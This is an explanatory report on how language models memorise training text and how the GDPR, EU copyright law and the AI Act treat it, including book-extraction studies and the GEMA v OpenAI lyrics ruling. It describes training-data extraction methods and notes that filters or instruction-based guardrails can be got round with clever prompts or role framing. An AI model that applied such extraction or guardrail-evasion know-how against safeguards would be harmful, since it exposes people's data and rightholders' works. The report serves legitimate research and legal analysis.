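# Removing memorised personal data, copyrighted text and harmful content from language models under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

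## How language models store training text, and which EU laws apply

A large language model is a program that writes text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies train the models on huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. During training, a model can store pieces of that text, such as a person's address, the words of a song or the recipe for a poison, closely enough to repeat them later. Researchers call this memorisation.

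Several European Union laws apply to memorised text. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) of 2016 lets people demand that an organisation erase or correct data about them. Two copyright directives, from 2001 and 2019, govern who may copy a work and when. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that develop AI models, but contains no right to erasure. Legislators wrote the GDPR and both directives before ChatGPT existed, largely with files and databases in mind, and much of the difficulty arises because a language model isn't much like either. A company whose model repeats something it shouldn't needs to know whether it may leave the text in the model and only block it from the output, or must remove it from the model.

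### How training stores text

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, short units that are often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. The model takes a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs, by a tiny amount, so that the actual token would have had a slightly higher probability. For a text made of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training lowers the sum

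$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that really follows. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The sum falls mostly because the weights come to reflect patterns that hold across many texts, such as grammar, or the fact that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is". But no general pattern predicts the digits of a phone number or the second line of a particular song. If such a passage appears often enough in the training text, the small adjustments to the weights can add up until the model reproduces it token by token, even though the procedure doesn't aim at copying. Reproducing a long passage is almost never due to luck. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would reproduce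 a given 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion tries, while one that gave each a probability of 0.99 would succeed about six times in ten.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, links exact reproduction to heavy duplication in the training data and to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), but *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites research that challenges the idea that exact repetition alone drives memorisation. The survey also defines "k-eidetic memorisation", which covers text that appears in no more than *k* training examples but that the right prompt can still extract. This is relevant to private people, whose details may appear on only one or two web pages.

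The usual test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies it to Pythia, a family of research models with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training. A passage counts as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next one, produces the following 32 exactly. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, a lot of the memorisation happened early in training, so a developer could not count on getting rid of it by going back to a recent saved copy. The paper also questions whether the strict 32-token rule is a robust definition, and it is easy to see why: a model that gets 31 tokens right and changes a comma fails the test. (How much text a model memorises varies a great deal between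 models and between texts.)

A language model keeps no separate record of a training text that someone could look up and delete. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) compares models with search engines, which keep an index whose entries point to web pages. To remove a person from the results, the operator deletes the entry, or the website deletes the page and the entry then drops out of the index. Google handled more than 3.2 million such removal requests in the five years from May 2014. In a language model, each training text changes many weights and each weight affects many outputs, so in general nobody can identify the weights that store a particular song or address. A company can delete a page from its training files, but this only affects models trained afterwards. It is also hard to find out what a model has stored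 about a person. People can prompt the model with their own names, but Zhang and colleagues note that the answers may not reveal everything the weights hold.

### Memorised, general and invented content

Much of a model's output is correct but is not memorised text. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying this difference, starts from the observation that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising any document that contains them. For example, a model may give a politician's birthplace, which is general knowledge found in many sources, without being able to reproduce any sentence that reported it.

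The distinction is fairly clear for copyright, which protects an author's expression but not the facts. It is much less clear for privacy, because data protection law covers information about a person however it is worded. A model can disclose someone's illness in a sentence that nobody has written before.

Language models can also make statements that come from no source, usually called hallucinations. Training favours likely continuations, which can be false. Zhang and colleagues twice gave ChatGPT, then running on the now outdated GPT-4, the same prompt about a professor of medicinal chemistry who had died. They got two different answers, both wrong, with errors about the professor's publications and date of death. A model can hallucinate without a false statement in its training data, so there may be no text to remove. Deleting the true pages about the professor could well make the answers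 worse.

Readers usually can't tell from a chatbot's output whether the model memorised a sentence about a person, pieced it together or made it up. Checking requires the training data, which companies often keep secret.

### Suppression, unlearning and retraining

Suppression stops content from appearing in a model's answers, though the content may remain in the weights. Alignment methods do this through further training that shapes how the model behaves. They include training it to refuse certain requests, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. An output filter is separate software that blocks or changes an answer before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues tried a cheaper method, adding a list of approved erasure requests to ChatGPT's instructions. With the list, ChatGPT declined to discuss a meeting between two people that it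 had described without it. This method takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but a cleverly worded prompt may get around it. Because it doesn't remove the data, Zhang and colleagues warn that a company relying on such guardrails alone may still break the law. Filters also protect only the company's own service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the filter.

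Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data, the forget set, had not been in its training set. The model should keep performing well on other data, the retain set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put this formally. Let $p^*$ be the output probabilities of a model retrained without the forget set, and $p_u$ those of the unlearned model. The task is then to find

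$$p_u=\arg\min_{p} D(p,\,p^*),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model and aims to come close. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the forget set and makes the actual next tokens less probable. That can wreck the model's other abilities, which is why most variants also train on a retain set.

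The formula compares only outputs, so a model could match $p^*$ on every prompt that anyone tries and still hold the text in its weights, in a form that a little further training brings back. Removal is a stronger condition, because it means changing the weights so that nobody can recover the content from them. Ren and colleagues therefore sort methods by whether they are intended to remove content or only suppress it, though they count both as unlearning. They also discuss evidence that many methods intended for removal may in practice only suppress. They suggest that data protection law "may demand strong guarantees of removal", whereas suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. This is a tentative opinion about the law from computer scientists, but it correctly identifies the point of disagreement, which is whether the law requires removal or accepts suppression.

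Retraining means building a new model from scratch on data without the offending text. It is the surest response, and the standard against which unlearning is judged, but it is slow. Meta's first LLaMA model, the example Zhang and colleagues use, trained from December 2022 to February 2023, while the common reading of the GDPR gives a company about a month to answer an erasure request. The company can take two more months for complex cases, so a single run of that length might just fit, but requests arrive one at a time throughout the year. Retraining also removes only the text the developer finds. If other pages quote the deleted page, the new model may memorise the quotation. Nor does retraining guarantee that the model will stop inventing statements.

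### The duties for each kind of content

| Content | Main EU source | What it requires | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | GDPR, Articles 16 and 17 | Correct inaccurate data; erase data where a legal ground applies | The person whom the data concern |
| Copyrighted text | Directive 2001/29, Article 2; Directive 2019/790, Article 4 | No copying without permission, unless an exception applies | The rightholder |
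| Harmful content | AI Act, risk duties | Assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission, as regulator |

A passage can belong in more than one row. A memoir, for example, is a copyrighted work that contains personal data, some of it about people who never agreed to be in the book.

The GDPR's *General provisions* define personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified indirectly, for instance by a location or an identification number. "Processing" includes storing and disclosing data, and the controller, who decides why and how data are processed, carries the main duties. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies training language models are controllers. A company outside the EU must also comply if it offers its service to people in the EU. European Commission guidance adds that personal data are protected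 however they are stored, and that anonymised data fall outside the GDPR only if the anonymisation is irreversible. It is less clear whether a model's weights "store" a person's data in this sense, and Europe's data protection regulators have issued an opinion on the question.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have the controller erase their personal data "without undue delay" where one of six grounds applies, subject to exceptions such as freedom of expression. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which implies that a false statement about someone can be personal data. A company that cannot locate such a statement in its model still has a duty to correct it, but no obvious way to do so.

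Filtering a model's output looks much more like restriction of processing than erasure under the GDPR. The regulation doesn't define erasure, but it lists it separately from restriction, which it defines as marking stored data to limit their later use. The right to erasure grew out of *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove certain links from its results for a man's name, while the newspaper page behind them stayed online. An AI company could argue from this case that making information hard to find is enough, but the analogy is weaker than it looks because Google was removing a link to someone else's page, whereas a company that relies on a filter leaves the data in its own product.

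The Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would, among other things, amend the GDPR for AI. None of these changes is law yet. The member states' governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own before February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), has a passage on memorised data. It covers only special categories of data, such as health or religion, that end up in a model although the developer did not need them. A controller that identifies such data should remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, notably re-engineering the model, the controller should instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.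 The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the same wording from the Commission's original proposal. Removing anything from a trained model tends to involve re-engineering it, so controllers could easily end up suppressing such data in most cases rather than removing them.

The ethical basis for these rules is control over information about oneself. A person may reasonably want a say in who keeps their medical history, whether or not anyone misuses it. The campaign group noyb appeals to this idea in *AI* (2026), which attacks another part of the Omnibus, an article that would let companies process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". In campaign language, noyb calls this "digital expropriation", because it would affect people who were never customers of an AI company and cover things they typed decades ago. The Council's text does refer to the existing right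 to object, although objecting afterwards gives a person less control than being asked first. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, also reports that the governments refused to narrow the definition of personal data as the Commission had wanted.

This interest in control also extends beyond current law. The GDPR does not cover the dead, so the professor's family could not use it to correct the false date of death, though they have an obvious reason to want the date right. The interest also has limits, as the exceptions in Article 17 show. For example, a politician's wish to control the record of a past scandal is not a good reason to remove it for everyone else.

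For copyrighted text, Article 2 of the European Union's Directive 2001/29 requires member states to give authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction of their works "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Copying a short extract can count as reproduction, since the European Court of Justice held in *Infopaq v DDF* (2009) that copyright protects parts of a work because they share the originality of the whole. A developer may therefore need permission, or an exception, when it copies a novel into its training files, possibly when the weights come to hold the novel's text, and again when the chatbot prints a page of it.

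Developers rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and similar information. Article 4 of the European Union's Directive 2019/790 permits such copying by anyone with lawful access to the work, and lets them keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply where rightholders have expressly reserved their rights, which they can do for online material by machine-readable means. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the exception covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. The dispute is over whether an exception for analysing texts also covers a model that contains one of them. These directives create no procedure like the GDPR's erasure request, so a rightholder who cannot resolve a complaint with the company has to go to court.

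The reproduction right serves authors' interest in their work. In *Infopaq* the court described the aim of the 2001 directive as securing authors an appropriate reward, so that they can go on creating. But the directives don't protect all of authors' interests. Bersh argues in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* that the opt-out reverses an old principle. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection arises automatically when someone creates a work, without any formality. The TDM exception leaves authors exposed unless they take a step to reserve their rights. A poet who has never heard of machine-readable reservations can therefore be left exposed, despite caring as much about the poems as a publisher with a legal department. A novelist may also lose readers to a model that picks up their style without memorising any of the novels, and have no claim over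 copying.

Harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, often describes no particular person and has no owner who objects. Some of it is legally published in textbooks. The main EU law covering it is the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (its term for models that can do many different tasks) to assess and reduce serious risks. This duty concerns what people could do with the model and does not prescribe removal, so suppressing the content can in principle satisfy it for as long as the suppression works. The Act also bans some uses of AI. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (June 2026) announced approval of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

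The protection of third parties justifies these rules. Someone injured by a home-made poison never signed up to the chatbot that explained how to make it, and the AI Act gives that person no right to have the model changed beforehand. The danger doesn't depend on the model's legal category, although the heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models. Removing the chemistry from a model's weights can also harm third parties, because the same knowledge helps students, and doctors who treat poisonings.

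## Measuring how much of a book a model has memorised

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. One model had stored nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, but most of the models had stored little or nothing of most of the books. Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe a language model as a giant copying machine with their books inside it, and the companies tend to answer that a model holds only statistical correlations. The study found that neither description holds in general.

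A copyright court decides whether a company copied a particular novel, and a GDPR erasure request concerns a particular person's data. Most earlier research reported averages over random samples of training text, which can't show whether a model has memorised that novel or that person's data.

### From a single match to a probability

Extraction means getting memorised text back out of a model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted usernames, phone numbers and other details of real people from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on text from the public web. They partly masked these details before publishing. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) adds Twitter handles and email addresses to the list. All of this data was already public, but the GDPR protects public personal data too.

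The usual word-for-word test checks only whether the model's most probable continuation matches the text. In ordinary use, a model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the memorised passage on one try and not on the next. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model produces the passage.

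Suppose the passage to be reproduced has 50 tokens. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct first token, $p_2$ the probability it gives to the correct second token once the first is in place, and so on. The probability of the whole passage is the product

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

To find this number, the software feeds the original passage through the model once and reads off the probability of each correct token, so it doesn't have to run the model thousands of times.

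The chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Someone who wants to see the passage at least once with probability $q$ therefore needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

tries, rounded up. With 0.99 for every correct token, $p$ is about 0.61, and a single try will probably succeed. At 0.9 per token, $p$ falls to about 0.005, and an even chance takes about 135 tries. That may sound like weak memorisation, but 0.005 is an enormous probability for 50 tokens in a row, given that the model chooses each one from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

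Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.001. To reach that threshold, the model has to give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. If $p$ is exactly 0.001, it takes 693 tries to have an even chance of producing the passage at least once.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used as training data. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand. The hand-picked books include works by authors who were suing Meta, some very popular titles and some obscure ones, so the sample has a larger share of famous books than Books3 as a whole. Nine of the 14 models belong to Meta's Llama family. All 14 date from 2024 or earlier and simply continue a text, without the further training that makes a chatbot refuse some requests.

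For each book, the researchers took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability of the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. *The Great Gatsby*, a short novel, yields roughly 27,000 passages. The passages overlap because nobody knows in advance which starting points will allow extraction. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

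In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.27%. Under stricter thresholds, passages that the model can reproduce word for word at least 1% of the time covered 90.89% of the book, and those it can reproduce at least 50% of the time covered 43.26%.

The test behind these figures supplies half of each passage from the real book, so they don't by themselves show that anyone could get the novel out of the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate the whole novel from just its opening words. The result scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison with the original, where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. One line looked invented, but the researchers found it in editions printed before 2004. The same procedure failed completely on *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing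 Meta. The model named some of the characters but didn't reproduce the text.

The table shows the coverage that Cooper and colleagues measured at the 0.001 threshold. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
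| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 30.6% | 81.2% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 49.1% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 1.5% | 8.4% | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| *The Beautiful Struggle* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The figure for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* understates the case, because the file included a foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B had not memorised. Orwell's own text is in there from beginning to end.)

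These models are hard to rank by how much they memorise, because the order changes with the book. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 can reproduce more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 can, but less than half as much of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Memorisation can also differ between books by the same author, as it does for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and *The Beautiful Struggle*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that US class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of all, suit memorisation claims poorly because each book needs its own test. A European organisation that sued for many rightholders at once would probably face the same problem.

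Averages don't show these differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Meta could truthfully cite that figure to call memorisation rare, even though J. K. Rowling could also truthfully say that the model contains her book. Partial copies can matter too, since the reproduction right covers parts of a work. For books at the bottom of the table, though, the extracted text is often little more than the copyright notice.

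A good model of English might produce some of these passages without having seen them. To check, Cooper and colleagues tested models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had left whole copyrighted books out of its training data, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced only a few famous quotations, such as a Bible passage and some lines from a speech by Barack Obama, which it had very likely learned from other sources. Extracting a passage is therefore good evidence that it was in the training data, but doesn't prove that the developer used the whole book.

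### Why models memorise some texts and not others

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that measured memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Each relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of memorisation. Larger models also memorised more in the other model families tested, but the effect of repetition was less consistent there because of peculiarities in the training sets.

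*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that tiny purpose-built models memorise less when the training set is larger. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that models memorise simple, predictable text more easily than complicated text.

The results for books mostly fit the idea that repetition increases memorisation. Very popular books had the highest coverage, probably because so many web pages quote them or host copies. But Llama 3.1 70B had 96% coverage of Harry Potter, while Llama 2 70B, an older model of the same size from the same developer, had 36%. Cooper and colleagues don't know why, though they doubt that duplicates alone explain the difference. They think developers' choices matter, notably whether to remove duplicates before training, and suggest that lawmakers might reasonably be less protective of a company that made choices it knew would increase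 memorisation.

Much the same factors affect how much personal data a model memorises. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models repeat details such as email addresses and phone numbers more often when they are larger or have had more training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers mixed emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron into the training text of two fairly small models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2B. The more personal information the training text contained, the more of it they could extract.

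The case of a private person whose address appears on one web page is more like that of *Sandman Slim* than of Harry Potter. Llama's training data included *Sandman Slim*, but the test found almost none of the book in the model. The model may well have stored nothing about the private person either, but that isn't certain, because *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes in its summary of the research that models can also memorise rare or unique sequences.

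Public figures are the people whose details a model has most likely memorised, but the freedom of expression exception to the GDPR's right to erasure is also strongest against them. Someone who has never been in the news usually has a better claim to erasure, but is much less likely to find out whether a model has memorised their details.

### What extraction can and cannot prove

A short match can be mistaken for memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict a few words of a passage it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from that data and on similar passages from entries dated after the training ended. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones exactly right, so roughly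 a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

Personal details are often short, which makes it hard to test whether a model has memorised them. If a company's addresses all have the form firstname.surname, a model could produce an employee's email address correctly without having stored it. The employee may not care about the difference, since the address is disclosed either way, but it matters a great deal to the model's developer because there may be no memorised text to remove. For dangerous instructions, the exact wording hardly matters, as a paraphrased recipe for a poison works just as well. Coverage is therefore a reasonable measure for copyright but a poor guide to the risks that the AI Act is concerned with.

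Missing memorised text is a bigger problem than wrongly counting text as memorised. Prompt length alone can change the result greatly. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Requiring an exact match also undercounts memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from its Wikipedia training data. The usual test, which allows one try and requires an exact match, found 0.61% of them. A test that used probabilities and allowed up to five token edits found 2.57%, and the gap between the two methods was wider for larger models. The paper also reports 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B that failed the exact test but passed the looser one. For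 about 80% of these, the exact words had zero probability. This can happen because the test, like much ordinary use, lets the model choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage with even one token outside those 40 gets a probability of zero. In some of the passages, the only difference was a space next to a dash.

A model can also memorise text that it would generate too rarely for anyone to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues looked for such text by pairing each of four books with a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. After removing quotations from older sources, they used the highest probability that the model gave to any passage in the newer book as a cut-off. They counted passages in the older book as memorised if their probability was above it, since predictability alone was unlikely to explain them. By this standard,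 the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, compared with 10.1% in the table, but only 12.3% of the book was recoverable word for word within 100,000 tries. The cut-offs for the four books ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. Even at $10^{-21}$, someone making a thousand tries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing the passage.

Which of these figures matters in law depends on whether the weights themselves can be a reproduction, a question a German court had to decide in *GEMA v OpenAI*. If they can, the 68.5% is relevant. If only the output counts, the relevant figure is 12.3% or less, since hardly anyone would try 100,000 times to get a passage from a thriller that most libraries have. Cooper and colleagues think that under US law the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the text than when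 a claimant's lawyer has to run thousands of prompts to get it. But a popular service may still produce an unlikely continuation many times. If a million people entered the same opening, about a thousand would see a continuation with a probability of 0.001.

Failure to show that text can be extracted from a model can be weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Kadrey and other authors lost in the United States, the court noted that neither side had shown sizeable extraction from the books at issue. One of those books, *We Were Eight Years in Power*, contains Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations". Starting from the essay's first sentence, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out about the first two-thirds of it, some 10,000 words, almost verbatim.

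A long match is thus strong evidence that a text is in the weights, while a failed extraction is only weak evidence that it isn't. This makes it hard for a company to show that it has complied with an erasure request. It can report that one method no longer recovers the data, but another prompt, a looser definition of a match or a lower threshold might still do so. Compliance is even harder for the person who made the request to check. Anyone with enough computing power can measure these probabilities in an open-weight model, but outsiders generally can't get the probability of every correct token from a closed model such as Claude or the ones behind ChatGPT, and have to rely on whatever the company chooses to test and publish.

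## GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics in a model as copyright copies

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs, both by having copies in the weights of two models and by reproducing the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The claimant was GEMA, which licenses music and collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, and it had written out large parts of them.

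The case concerns the reproduction right in Article 2 of Directive 2001/29, which Germany implements in section 16 of its Copyright Act. The 2025 judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) is titled *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (roughly, "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model"). It is a first-instance ruling and OpenAI has appealed.

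### The songs and the prompts

The songs include "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, two by Herbert Grönemeyer and three by Rolf Zuckowski. GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and some custom chatbots built on GPT-4o for the lyrics by title, or for the chorus and then the first and second verses. ChatGPT did not search the web for its answers, so it couldn't have copied the words from a website. But the lawyers had told the custom chatbots that they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

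ChatGPT reproduced most of the lyrics of five of the nine songs. For the other four, it got a verse or a chorus right and made up other parts. When asked for "36 Grad", for example, it gave the chorus word for word and then made up a first verse.

OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics, but the parties disagreed about whether the models contained them. GEMA argued that the models held all nine lyrics complete and unchanged. It said that a trained model always computes the same probabilities from the same input, and that a separate step, designed by OpenAI, then chooses randomly among the likely tokens. GEMA blamed that step for the mistakes in the lyrics the models produced. OpenAI replied that its models hold only relationships between words, learned from the training data as a whole, and that no set of weights represents a particular song. It said that the probability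 of a particular sequence of words doesn't exist until a user enters a prompt.

OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by repeating its prompts and setting up the chatbots as lyrics experts. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, including multiplying six by six and naming Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. LG München I accepted that users can provoke such output, but thought the example helped GEMA, whose own questions were short and contained none of the lyrics.

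The court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. This reasoning is convincing for the five songs that ChatGPT reproduced nearly whole, but less convincing for Grönemeyer's "Männer", where the court relied on 15 correct words surrounded by invented ones. The court also stated that training had incorporated the complete lyrics into the weights, but ChatGPT's answers don't show this for the four songs it got partly wrong. GEMA's explanation for the errors may be right, and measuring the probability of each correct token could have tested it. The court didn't need that measurement, since the reproduction right also covers parts of a work.

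### Why the court treated the weights as a copy

Under German case law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. GEMA therefore had to show that the lyrics were fixed in the models and that people could perceive them with some technical aid. The second was easy to show because ChatGPT users could read the lyrics on a screen.

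On fixation, LG München I relied on the directive's broad wording and compared a model with an MP3 file. An MP3 leaves out the parts of a recording that people can't hear, yet the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a copy. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to the weights that hold a given song. The Munich court replied that the information about a picture is also scattered through the file in a progressive JPEG. In its view, copyright law doesn't require a copy to be a separate, identifiable block of data.

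Some legal writers had tried to derive such a requirement from *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 case about a spreadable cheese. The Court of Justice held that copyright cannot protect a taste, because people can't identify it precisely and objectively. The Munich court found nothing in that decision that narrows the reproduction right. It also declined to decide how memorisation works. It held that whether a model is said to store its training text or, as OpenAI preferred, to "reflect" it doesn't matter for copyright, so long as the lyrics are in the model and can be reproduced.

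The comparison with MP3 is weak in one respect, because a music player recovers the same song from the file every time, whereas a language model produces a memorised text with a probability that can be close to one or extremely small. The court left unclear whether a text that the model would almost never produce counts as a copy. In one passage it considered it enough that the model can generate "statistically probable" token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics, which suggests that such a text is not a copy. In another it held that a copy exists even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's weights, which suggests that it might be. The court didn't have to choose between the two, because simple questions were enough to make the model reproduce the lyrics of the nine songs.

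German lawyers disagree about this part of the ruling. Förster (2026), a law professor, notes in lecture slides that some legal scholars agree with the court that memorisation is a reproduction. In its judgment, the court cites a leading commentary that takes a different view on whether a work counts as perceptible if only someone with full access to the weights can retrieve it.

### Why the text and data mining exception didn't help OpenAI

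OpenAI's main defence was the TDM exception. It argued that EU legislators knew about AI training when they wrote the exception, and that permission to train must extend to any copies that training leaves in the model. The court agreed with the first half of this. It divided the life of a model into three phases:

1. A developer collects texts and converts them into a form that the training software can read.
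2. The software analyses the texts and adjusts the weights.
3. Users enter prompts and the model produces answers.

According to LG München I, the exception covers the copies made in phase 1 because they serve only to prepare an analysis. The analysis in phase 2 needs no permission as long as it only extracts information, such as syntax rules or which words tend to occur together, since copyright doesn't protect such information. Memorisation also happens in phase 2, but it copies the work itself into the model. The directive permits copies made "for the purposes of" text and data mining, and the court reasoned that a copy left in the finished model serves no further analysis.

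OpenAI had called the repetition of training text a "rare bug" and said that it didn't design its models to do so. That account counted against it, because the court said that a copy made by accident is not made for the purpose of text and data mining.

The weakest step in the court's reasoning is the move from "unintended" to "not for the purposes of". If a developer can't analyse billions of pages without memorising some of them, the memorised copies are arguably a by-product of mining and share its purpose. The court considered this possibility but held that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works at all. It reasoned that legislators provided no payment for authors under the exception because they expected mining to do authors little harm, and that a lasting copy of the whole work in a commercial product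 contradicts that assumption. It also saw no reason why authors alone should bear a risk that developers create.

The court therefore didn't have to decide whether GEMA had opted out of text and data mining in a valid form, which the parties had argued about at length. The same reasoning would help authors who never opted out, because an opt-out is only needed for copies that the exception covers.

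OpenAI also argued that the separate exception for research organisations applied because its parent was a non-profit. An organisation with commercial aims qualifies for that exception only if it reinvests all its profits in research or works under a state-recognised public-interest mandate. OpenAI hadn't claimed to do either.

### Who is responsible for the answers

The court held OpenAI directly liable for the copies that arise when an answer appears on a user's device and in the stored chat history. OpenAI had argued that the user makes these copies, like someone recording a radio programme, and that the company only supplies the machine. The court rejected this because OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and had designed and trained the models, while GEMA's questions supplied none of the content. The court also held that OpenAI makes the lyrics available to the public, which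 requires only that people can call them up.

The invented lines didn't help OpenAI either, because a version with errors still infringes if the original elements of the song remain recognisable. The court found the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" and the 15 words from "Männer" original enough to be protected. A user who provokes an output, as in OpenAI's riddle, might be responsible for it instead, but the court didn't say how elaborate the prompt must be.

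The court found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known about memorisation since 2021 at the latest. The court gave that year as the date of the study in which Carlini and colleagues extracted personal details from GPT-2. OpenAI had helped to confirm the results, and one of its employees co-wrote the study.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by presenting garbled lyrics as their work. It considered the intrusion too minor because it affected only the lyricists' professional lives.

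### What the order forbids and how OpenAI could obey it

The order bans OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models without GEMA's consent. A second ban covers reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how far it has used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and must pay damages. The first ban refers to GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the models in which the infringement happened, but the court expected OpenAI to work out which other acts the ban covers. A newer model that has memorised the same songs could well fall under it.

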